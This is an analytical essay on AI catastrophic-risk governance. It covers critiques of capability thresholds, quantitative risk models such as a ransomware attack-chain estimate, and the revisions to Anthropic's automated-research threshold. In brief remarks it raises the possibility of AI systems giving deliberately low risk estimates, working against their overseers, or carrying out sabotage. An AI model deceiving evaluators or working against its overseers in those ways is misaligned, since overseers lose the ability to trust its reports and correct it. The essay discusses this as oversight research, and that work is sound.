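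Two of the three advisers prefer open release to restricted release, two prefer restricted release to no release, and two prefer no release to open release. Whatever the group chooses, a majority would rather have something else. This could happen even if the advisers agreed on every fact about the model, because they care about different things.

This does not happen with every set of preferences. If the third adviser ranked restricted release above open release, restricted release would beat both alternatives. It also cannot happen when there are only two options, as in a yes-or-no vote on whether a model may go on sale. Arrow's theorem is about combining preferences, so it does not settle whether factual questions have correct answers. Stirling goes too far when he concludes that, under ambiguity, a definitive science-based decision is a contradiction in terms. The charge depends only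 on the weaker claim that better measurements may not produce agreement among people whose values differ.

Stirling thinks experts keep producing single answers from mixed evidence because such answers are politically useful, helping officials to justify decisions and manage blame. In 1999, Unilever paid for a study in which he and his colleagues recorded how leading advisers on genetically modified crops ranked the policy options, and how each ranking depended on the adviser's framing. Civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use", but when the cabinet minister Mo Mowlam finally saw them, she welcomed having the alternatives laid out. Stirling also argues that established interests are best placed to get their own framing accepted as neutral.

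Stirling briefly applied this argument to AI himself in *Towards a more convivial politics of science*, written in 2019. He includes AI among the fields where the question of which direction to take, or whether to proceed at all, is reduced to how fast to go and what risk to tolerate. Companies had not yet published capability thresholds, but the description fits them reasonably well. A threshold mostly determines which safeguards a more capable model needs, on the assumption that someone will build it.

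Powerful interests can also benefit from doubt. Stirling acknowledges in the same essay that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exaggerated uncertainty when the evidence turned against them. An AI company could do the same by arguing that limits on its models cannot be justified because nobody can calculate the danger. Knowing who benefits from a classification is a reason to examine it closely, but it does not show whether it is right.

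Stirling thinks officials can act before everyone agrees. His model is the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, which makes a decision and also reports its members' different recommendations and their reasons. A regulator could similarly publish experts' competing views on an AI threshold along with the limit it chose.

### The errors the charge predicts

If developers are using methods from the wrong class, their frameworks should contain certain errors. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI, examines version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. Kasirzadeh treats the policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company used capability tests and other evidence to place each model on a scale of safety levels. Kasirzadeh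 identifies six problems with this approach, and they match the errors one would expect if the charge were correct.

Two of the problems concern dangers that are not on the list. Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model". That left out cases where several models, each below the threshold, could together do what none could do alone. It also left out indirect causes, such as an AI arms race that makes war more likely. Newer rules have closed only part of this gap. California's law also counts material contributions to a catastrophe, but only if the harm comes from a single incident. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

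Every safety rule leaves something out, though, and taking every imaginable danger seriously would make it impossible to act. Hansson gives the example of polywater, a supposed new form of water. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that it might spread and replace all the natural water on Earth. Polywater turned out not to exist, but if laboratories had stopped their experiments in response, they might never have found that out.

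Hansson suggests giving more weight to unknown dangers when the uncertainty falls mainly on one side of a choice, when the technology is new, when its effects have no clear limits in space or time, and when it interferes with a complex system that may not recover. By these criteria, unknown dangers from frontier AI deserve considerable weight. The models are new, and a developer cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download. It is less clear that the uncertainty is one-sided, because not building powerful AI could also have large unforeseen effects, such as diseases left uncured.

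Three more of Kasirzadeh's problems concern false reassurance about models below the threshold. Anthropic had left its highest safety levels undefined, which could give the impression that safeguards would always keep up with capabilities. The company relied on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but testers cannot try every input or anticipate every user. Developers also classified their own models, without adequate accountability if they rated a dangerous model as safe. Hansson and van den Berg both call this general kind of error an "illusion of control".

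Comparisons of marginal risk can add to the reassurance. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if companies keep comparing new models with their own earlier ones or with competitors' models, the total risk can grow unnoticed. Ten releases that each raise the risk by a tenth would multiply it by about 2.6, although no single release would look alarming. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to add no risk.

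This error matters more when a company relies on a low result alone. Google DeepMind accepts such a result as sufficient, so it is more exposed than Anthropic, which also assesses the remaining risk as a whole.

Stirling cites history as evidence that official assessments tend to understate danger. Asbestos, heavy metals and many pesticides proved far more dangerous than regulators had first accepted. But these cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they show that understating a danger can be disastrous, not how often assessments do it. Measuring that would also require counting the assessments that were accurate or too cautious.

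Kasirzadeh also argues that value judgements can be mistaken for measurements. Anthropic's first policy gave thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as examples of a catastrophe, without justifying those amounts. Anyone who chooses such figures is judging the value of human life, and a company could press for higher figures to avoid stricter rules. Fry describes a similar problem in food safety. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom used very different methods to score risks under the same European rules, and their results differed accordingly.

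It is a mistake to present a value judgement as a scientific finding, because people who disagree with it then appear to be disputing the facts. Making the judgement is not itself a mistake. California's legislators had to choose some number of deaths, and they did so in a public vote.

On this evidence, the critics have a stronger case that threshold regimes are incomplete than that they are unsound, and most of them argue only that the regimes are incomplete. Kasirzadeh wants companies to revise their frameworks and governments to build them into regulation, with more cautious thresholds at the higher levels. Fry recommends combining risk-based rules with other regulatory tools. Van den Berg would add preparation for unpredictable attacks, and Stirling accepts conventional risk assessment for familiar dangers.

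### The premise each reply denies

Those who say that analysts can estimate the risk deny premise 2. They think analysts can list the main routes to catastrophe and give each a defensible range of probabilities, even if the ranges are wide. This view responds directly to the argument from missing knowledge but barely addresses the argument from contested framing, because people can agree on a probability and still disagree about how much risk people should have to accept.

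Defenders who regard thresholds as placeholders can accept premise 2 and deny premise 1. They argue that a threshold can be worth having even if it does not measure the danger reliably, provided it prompts a closer look while better methods develop. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes this approach, calling for "good, not perfect" thresholds because evidence is scarce. Premise 3 remains a problem for this reply, since people can trust a temporary threshold too much as easily as a permanent one.

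The precautionary reply also denies premise 1, but on the grounds that a limit can be justified without any odds. On this view, a plausible route to severe and irreversible harm is reason enough to require safeguards, and strict uncertainty is the reason for having a threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* leans this way, advising regulators and companies to err on the side of safety when data are limited. But people who disagree about which harms matter will also disagree about which precautions are worth taking, so contested framing is a difficulty for this reply too.

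## The reply that the risk can be estimated

Some critics of current thresholds want more calculation. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer accept much of the argument from missing knowledge and think that developers of frontier AI face outcomes nobody can foresee. They see this as a reason for companies to publish a single number for the risk, whereas Stirling would see it as a reason for experts to stop giving officials such numbers.

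A review of frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by early 2025 found that none stated how much risk the company would accept once its safeguards were in place, and none set up a process for estimating probabilities. OpenAI and xAI have since promised to make estimates, but they still give no maximum acceptable risk.

Anthropic's policy at the time left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments, on the grounds that nobody yet understood the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that leaving out a danger amounts to assuming it is small. In their view, a company could justify the omission by arguing that the chance of a catastrophe through persuasion is below a stated percentage, but not by citing poor understanding, which should widen the estimate rather than remove it. They prefer a guess to an unstated assumption because other people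 can see the guess and criticize it.

A numerical prediction is also much easier to refute than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses barely move, the analysts know they have something to fix.

Collman and colleagues expect honest estimates of the total risk to be high, because they think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's level of understanding. They suspect that companies avoid making estimates because the numbers would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny can still accept the argument for publishing, and would presumably expect the totals to reassure people. Both sides would struggle to estimate how much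 of the total comes from dangers nobody has thought of, because no one can calculate that part from known routes to harm.

Believers in subjective probability can add that a company's decision to proceed implies an estimate of the risk, even if the company never states one. Suppose that releasing a model would bring benefits worth $10 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Release is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, so a company that weighs these amounts and goes ahead is acting as if the chance is below that.

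The argument yields only an upper limit, since a company that believed the chance was 1 in 2,000 would make the same decision as one that believed it was 1 in 2 billion. The limit also depends on whose losses the company counts. If it expected to bear only 1 percent of the losses, it would gain from a release with a risk of almost 1 in 10. An outsider therefore cannot infer a company's beliefs from its decisions without also knowing what it cares about. Still, the argument shows that declining to estimate a risk is not neutral.

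### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

If companies ought to give numbers, they need a way to produce them. The usual one is to split a rare accident into more familiar events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale attempt to do this for a complex engineered system. The study used two kinds of diagram.

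An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building leaks one time in 10. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a radioactive release. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, and could supply the figure for emergency cooling. If the system has two pumps that each fail independently 5 percent of the time, both will fail 0.25 percent of the time. If operators also leave a crucial valve shut 0.75 percent of the time, the system fails about 1 percent of the time.

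In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed these methods but judged that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. Analysts can evidently understand how accidents happen and still be far too confident in their estimates of how likely those accidents are.

A reactor's risk is also easier to estimate than a frontier model's. A reactor's parts have known jobs and known ways of failing, while people can put a general-purpose AI model to almost any use, and its errors may look like correct answers. In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors, including Rogero, proposed a way to adapt the reactor method to AI. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They ask how the system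 could cause harm by being good at something and by being bad at it. Then they place each harm in a broad band of likelihood and a band of severity, on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic.

To estimate likelihood, Wisakanto and her co-authors suggest multiplying the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone then misuses it, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. Broad bands reflect uncertainty better than precise figures, but multiplying them produces an even broader range. If the bands are 10 to 100 percent, 1 to 10 percent and 0.1 to 1 percent, the result is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Murray and colleagues worry instead that such a systematic search may turn up more scenarios than anyone can handle.

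Krystal Jackson and colleagues want probabilities that can trigger a decision. Their 2026 proposal for cyber threats uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each arrow shows that one factor affects the probability of another. The network can include defences as well as attacks, and analysts can update it with new evidence. For example, suppose analysts start with a 10 percent chance that a model would give attackers serious help. They run an exercise that succeeds 80 percent of the time if the model would give such help and 20 percent of the time if it would not. A success raises the probability to about 31 percent, which would trigger an audit if a regulator had set the threshold at 25 percent in advance.

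This would be a risk threshold with an actual probability in it, but analysts would have to supply many estimates. A yes-or-no factor that depends on ten other yes-or-no factors needs 1,024 separate probabilities. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### A worked model of ransomware

The most detailed published numbers come from SaferAI, a research organisation where Malcolm Murray leads work on risk modelling methods. Its analysts choose a scenario and estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage a successful one does. They first do this for a world with little or no AI. Experts then estimate how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete certain test tasks, and a computer combines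 the answers.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into smaller companies, steal and encrypt their data, and hope for a ransom of around $100,000. The table gives the estimates without AI. The low and high values are meant to leave a 5 percent chance that the true value is lower and a 5 percent chance that it is higher.

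| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups making this kind of attack** | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| **Attempts per group per year** | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| **Getting into the network** | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| **Running malicious code** | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| **Gaining administrator rights** | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| **Finding the important systems** | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| **Spreading to other machines** | 50% | 65% | 80% |
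| **Collecting data** | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| **Keeping remote control** | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| **Getting the data out** | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| **Encrypting files** | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| **Receiving a ransom** | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if the previous one did. Multiplying the most likely values gives about a 6 percent chance that an attempt succeeds technically and about a 2 percent chance that it brings in a ransom. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would collect roughly 38 ransoms in that time.

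The figure of ten groups comes from a chain of assumptions. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates, the individuals and groups who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They assume that 200 of these are groups of the right size, then keep the 40 percent that target companies of the right size, the 40 percent of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29 percent of those that get in through unpatched software. Published figures for how often ransomware attacks involve data theft ranged from 30 to 96 percent, partly because they measured different things, and Murray and colleagues used 40 percent because it was the most usable.

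They estimated the number of attempts a year in three ways, getting a ceiling of 150 from a group's staffing, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the need for about one ransom a month to keep the group motivated. They settled on 200. Both of the higher figures assume that about 10 percent of attempts succeed technically, but the probabilities of the steps in their model multiply to about 6 percent, which would raise the figures to roughly 550 and 630. This may not matter much, since they relied mostly on staffing. But nobody could have spotted the mismatch if they had only written that such attacks were "fairly common", which is one reason to publish numbers.

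Adding AI makes the estimates much less certain. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave up to 50 estimates for the ransomware model, discussed them with the others and then revised them. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of each step. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

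For the other eight models, an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaced the experts by playing five kinds of security specialist. When the researchers also tried this on the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger than Claude's, sometimes more than ten times as large.

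Seven of the nine risk models estimated more risk with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI, with the largest increase in phishing, and the other two estimated less. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average even where their central estimate hardly changed, so some of the apparent fall in risk comes from the method. The risk models also assume that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards and that defenders do not adapt, and both assumptions push the estimates up. The models leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which pushes the estimates down. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and offer them for others to correct.

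Cybercrime is one of the easier risks to estimate, because attacks happen every day and money is a natural measure of the damage. Neither is true of losing control of an AI system. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the risk. For example, if attacks happened once every ten years on average, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 30 years. But that limit applies to the risk before capable AI models, so it doesn't show how much those models add.

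### Imagining what has not happened

All these methods need scenarios. In *Dark Speculation*, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors ask where the scenarios should come from.

An analyst can assign probabilities only to distinct events that someone can describe. Drug regulators usually work with such events. They know what liver damage is and how serious it is, so with a new drug they mostly have to find out how often it occurs. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make this possible. Many harms from frontier AI have not happened yet, and nobody has thought of them. Red-teaming cannot identify them, because testers look for harms they can already imagine. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is about as bad as things can get, a tendency the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius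 problem.

Carpenter and his co-authors divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that no one has thought of. Nobody can list every possible catastrophe, but people can add to the list by imagining more.

They describe the losses with a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average yearly rate, λ, and each causes a loss of random size, Z. After t years, the total loss is

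X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far. If the average loss per catastrophe is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. For example, one catastrophe every 20 years with an average loss of $40 billion gives an expected loss of $2 billion a year. About 95 percent of years would pass without any loss, and even a whole decade would have a 61 percent chance of doing so. A quiet decade would therefore be weak evidence that the estimate was too high. The full model adds small, continuous losses, which the scenario exercise deliberately ignores.

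To estimate λ and ξ for events that have never happened, *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed stories and a separate group of insurance underwriters put numbers on them. It borrows the idea from a US government programme for terrorism insurance. Officials described a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and insurers had to estimate their losses. In the AI version, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and contaminates New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 riders. Underwriters would estimate how often such an attack might happen and what it would cost. An agency would combine their answers with data on real events, publish the result and commission another story.

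Keeping the two groups apart means sceptical outsiders judge each story. Otherwise a vivid account of the end of the world might alone push the estimate high enough that a regulator would ban a model. Carpenter and his co-authors also want stories to include moments when someone could have prevented the disaster, because these show where precautions would help.

The terrorism programme is only a partial precedent, however, because it asked insurers to estimate losses from its Atlanta scenario, not how likely the scenario was. Insurers know which buildings they cover near a street corner in Atlanta, but they have no comparable records of how often terrorists use AI to design nerve agents.

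The mathematical results compare an analyst who uses the stories with one who does not and who notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. The second analyst underestimates the yearly loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ × ξ is the expected yearly loss from the imagined catastrophes. If that loss is $5 billion and the analyst notices a fifth of it, the estimate is $4 billion too low. The estimate also understates how much losses can vary. If analysts without the stories gradually improve on their own, the stories help most in the early rounds. A government should keep commissioning stories until another round would cost more than it is worth.

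These results establish less than the algebra suggests, because "too low" here means lower than the estimate based on the stories, and leaving losses out of a sum always makes it smaller. Whether the larger sum is closer to the truth depends on how accurate the underwriters are. The main version of the model assumes that their overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If they exaggerate every story, adding stories makes the total less accurate, and Carpenter and his co-authors accept that an analyst could do better by ignoring an over-anxious panel.

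The model also assumes that one catastrophe does not make another more likely and that the average loss is finite. But *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new technique. An AI system working against its overseers might choose harms they had not imagined. However many stories people write, the estimate leaves out the losses that nobody has imagined. The process can move particular dangers out of the "ignorance" category in Stirling's grid, but it cannot measure how much ignorance remains.

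### How wide the answers are

A simple chain of estimates with invented numbers shows what happens when every input is uncertain. Suppose analysts want to know how many deaths a new AI model would add each year by helping people carry out biological attacks.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempts per year** | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| **Added chance that an attempt succeeds** | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
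| **Deaths if it succeeds** | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| **Added deaths per year** | 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 |

Each input could be ten times higher or lower than the central value, so the highest result is a million times the lowest. If a regulator set a limit of 1,000 deaths a year, the model would pass on the central estimates and fail badly on the high ones. Two careful analysts could disagree about whether to release the model, and neither would have made a mistake.

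Modellers would object that all three inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together. They would run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each input and multiplies them. Suppose each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, the inputs are independent, and each follows a bell curve on a scale where each step is ten times the last. Then 90 percent of the results fall between about 2 and 5,400 deaths a year, and about 17 percent exceed the limit of 1,000. A regulator could use that answer if it had decided in advance what chance of exceeding the limit it would tolerate.

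In the simulation, the middle result is still 100 deaths a year, but the average is about 1,900 because a few combinations of inputs produce very high death tolls. The model therefore passes a limit of 1,000 if the regulator applies it to the middle result, but fails if the regulator applies it to the average. That choice depends partly on how much weight rare disasters deserve, which more data would not settle. The range also depends heavily on the assumption that the three inputs are independent. If they always rose and fell together, the range would widen again to the full 0.1 to 100,000.

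The modellers' best answer is that a wide range is useful for showing what to study next. In this example, a trial with volunteers might narrow the added chance of success to between 0.05 and 0.2 percent. The extremes would then be 0.5 and 20,000 deaths, which differ by a factor of 40,000 instead of a million. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend using risk models to decide which tests to run, which a developer can do without believing the total.

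This helps most when one input contributes much more uncertainty than the others. In SaferAI's nine cyber models, Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed similar amounts. Some inputs are also much easier to study than others. Researchers can test whether an AI model helps volunteers with a laboratory task, but they cannot run an experiment to find out how many people will try to start an epidemic.

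### What the modellers have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray, Wisakanto and Jackson are among its authors, so its list of difficulties comes largely from people who want risk modelling to succeed.

The most serious difficulty for thresholds is that modellers can work through only a few scenarios, so their risk totals may be best understood as lower bounds. A lower bound is enough to show that a model is too dangerous, but to show that it is safe enough, a company needs an upper bound that allows for the scenarios nobody modelled.

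No one can yet check the totals either. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in question have not happened, and the estimates are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can test individual steps, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers, and can check whether the conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the inputs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that passing such checks does not make a risk model accurate. The baseline is also becoming harder to establish, because as attackers adopt AI, fewer attacks without it will be available for comparison.

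Most risk models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Five inputs have ten possible pairwise connections and ten inputs have 45, so adding detail quickly creates more connections than the data can support. Some participants worried that very detailed models would give a false impression of accuracy. Simpler models leave more out, and neither works well when attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month.

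Expert judgement fills many of these gaps, but few people know enough about both AI and the relevant danger. Several participants wanted to test experts simulated by AI further because they are cheaper and always available. But AI systems would then be estimating the danger from AI systems, which is circular, and a sufficiently capable system might have its own reasons to give a low estimate.

The workshop's main suggestion was to build several models on different assumptions and compare them, as climate scientists do. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but both rank one safeguard as preventing more of it than another. Such agreement is useful, though less reassuring if both models depend on the same few experts. Participants also thought that evidence good enough for choosing between safeguards might not be good enough for enforcing a limit. A company could therefore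 have good reasons for building one safeguard first and still be unable to show that its AI model was below any particular level of risk.

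## The reply that thresholds are working placeholders

The pragmatic defence of capability thresholds starts from the fact that a company must decide whether to release a model even if it cannot say how much risk the model poses. Supporters agree with the critics that nobody can yet reliably estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe, and they give this as the reason for using capability instead. A company that promises tighter security once a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen has not calculated the risk and need not claim to have. It has picked something it can already test for and can replace when a better measure comes along.

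### Why capability stands in for risk

The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up, makes the industry's version of the argument in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The brief calls capability an "indirect proxy for risk". The Forum prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, which can miss a small model with dangerous abilities and trigger testing of many large, harmless ones. It also prefers them to thresholds based on estimated risk, because AI has no long record of failures like aviation's. The drawback is that a capability threshold can ignore how people will use the model after its release. The Forum's members wrote many of these thresholds, so its endorsement is weak evidence that they work, though it does suggest that the industry sees them as a compromise rather than as calculations.

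Koessler and colleagues also want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, after using computing power to pick out the models worth testing. But they want the thresholds tied to risk, so a company should first decide how much risk it would accept, then build a risk model to find the capability that would push the risk over that limit.

To use invented numbers, suppose a company will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance that its model enables a deadly biological attack, and its analysts think five groups a year would seriously try. Without safeguards, the limit allows the model to raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 50,000. If safeguards would stop nine in ten of the groups from getting any help, the allowed increase is 1 in 5,000. The company would then look for the abilities that give roughly that much help and base its capability threshold on them.

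If 50 groups would try instead of five, both figures fall tenfold. Because the guesses matter so much, Koessler and colleagues say that risk estimates should inform a decision without settling it. If an estimate is above the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It might also leave a capability threshold where it is despite such an estimate, if it has good reason to distrust it.

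Rough estimates can still expose inconsistencies. A company's threshold for cyberattacks might allow a hundred times as many expected deaths as its threshold for biological weapons, and nobody would notice without a common unit. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But the company gains from a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that it is harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate. They would give risk thresholds more weight as estimates improve, and they want companies to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm so that estimates improve faster.

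The other part of the defence concerns the form of the promise, an if-then commitment in which a company says now what it will do if a model reaches a certain capability. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, had earlier argued for such commitments because people can agree on them while disagreeing about how likely the danger is. Someone who thinks AI will not help anyone build a weapon for 20 years loses little by promising safeguards for when it can, and someone who expects it in two years gets a company that has prepared. Neither has to estimate a probability, but they do have to agree later on whether a model has reached the capability.

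Companies can use this defence only if they claim no more for their thresholds than a placeholder can deliver. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Nobody can know whether safeguards do that without some estimate of the risk, so the misclassification charge fits that policy fairly well, even though its thresholds contained no probabilities. GovAI noted that Anthropic removed the phrase in February 2026. Anthropic still presents its recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low" across the industry, which is a similar but softer claim.

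### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, so it has the longest record for testing the defence. When it announced the 2026 rewrite, it listed its hopes from 2023 and said how each had turned out.

| Expectation in 2023 | Anthropic's verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Internal forcing function:** staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching and training new models | Met: the company built better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and activated its stronger safeguards in May 2025 |
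| **Race to the top:** other companies would adopt similar policies, which might go on to shape laws | Met: OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks, and governments began to require them |
| **Consensus about risk:** evidence from a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act | Mostly not met: Anthropic was often unsure whether a model had crossed |
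| **Later coordination:** governments would help with safeguards too demanding for one company | Not met so far: government action was slow, and policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth |

The policy worked best where Anthropic could act alone without giving up too much. How much it contributed to the race to the top is harder to judge, because governments were pressing companies in the same direction, most visibly at the Seoul summit. The coordination it hoped for matters most at the higher levels. Anthropic cites RAND, a research organisation, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

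The failure to produce consensus does the most damage to the placeholder defence, because it is a failure of the "if". Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its biology tests could no longer show that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. The company applied the stronger safeguards anyway. A vague threshold was enough for a developer willing to be cautious to its own disadvantage, but it gave that developer little evidence to show a sceptical competitor or a senator.

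### The rewriting of the AI research threshold

A placeholder should change as people learn more, so a revised threshold should be judged by the reason for the revision. Anthropic's retirement of one early threshold largely fits this defence. Under its 2023 policy, an AI system's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would trigger stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It explained that it had wanted to "establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats", and had since concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for those safeguards. The changelog gives no evidence for that conclusion, but a better understanding of the threat is the right kind of reason to revise a placeholder.

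In the same update, Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. It has rewritten that one repeatedly.

| Version | What counts as crossing | What Anthropic attached to it | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March 2025** | Level 4: a model can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Level 5: two years of progress in one | Level 4: protection against theft by non-state hackers, and a written case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Level 5: at least protection against state hackers | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
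| **February 2026** | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Its own safety plans; protection against state hackers and a "strong argument" for safety became recommendations to the industry | One company cannot secure the industry alone; fixed lists of controls were too rigid |
| **April 2026** | As before, but explicitly a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity | Much as in February | Readers had found the wording unclear |
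| **July 2026** | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles and seems likely to accelerate further | Much as in February | A steady overall pace should not count |

For the Level 5 threshold in its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms added another 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after the main training run added a further threefold. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year. Two years of that growth in one year would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The number looks like a measurement, but it would have been hard to enforce as one because the threefold figure was an informal estimate. A twofold estimate would have put the threshold at about 550, and a fourfold estimate at about 2,200.

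Level 4 caused problems sooner. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped Level 4 and kept only the more distant threshold. GovAI pointed out that this also removed the promise of a written safety case.

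That sequence looks bad, but Anthropic had already promised reports on the danger of sabotage for its more capable models, whether or not they reached Level 4, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day. The February policy also added a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. The new threshold covers part of what Level 4 was for, and a model can reach it with only a moderate ability to act alone. Still, the reasons Anthropic gave were that it could not measure its distance from some thresholds, that the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company, and that pausing while competitors carried on could make the world less safe. Only the first has much to do with science, and Anthropic did not say that automating a junior researcher's job had turned out to be safe.

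The April and July changes mainly concerned what the threshold means. The April clarification ruled out reading it as a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would have been easier to satisfy than a doubling of progress because progress also depends on things like computing power. By July, Anthropic no longer used the average pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also explains that AI tools that merely offset a slowdown elsewhere do not count, because the threshold should capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems.

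This distinction is sensible, but it oddly makes a threshold that began as a description of a model's ability depend partly on the supply of chips. Suppose a model doubles the pace of research in a year when a chip shortage halves it. Progress stays level, so the model doesn't cross the threshold. In a year without a shortage, the same model would cross it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out the new wording in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and the company's clearest tests had stopped registering improvements. METR, an outside reviewer, was less sure of the company's judgement. METR (2026) had already reviewed the section on automated research in the February Risk Report, and said in May that it expected changes to the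 public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days after that review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before the declaration, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned a single model, while the declaration concerned the direction of the company's research.

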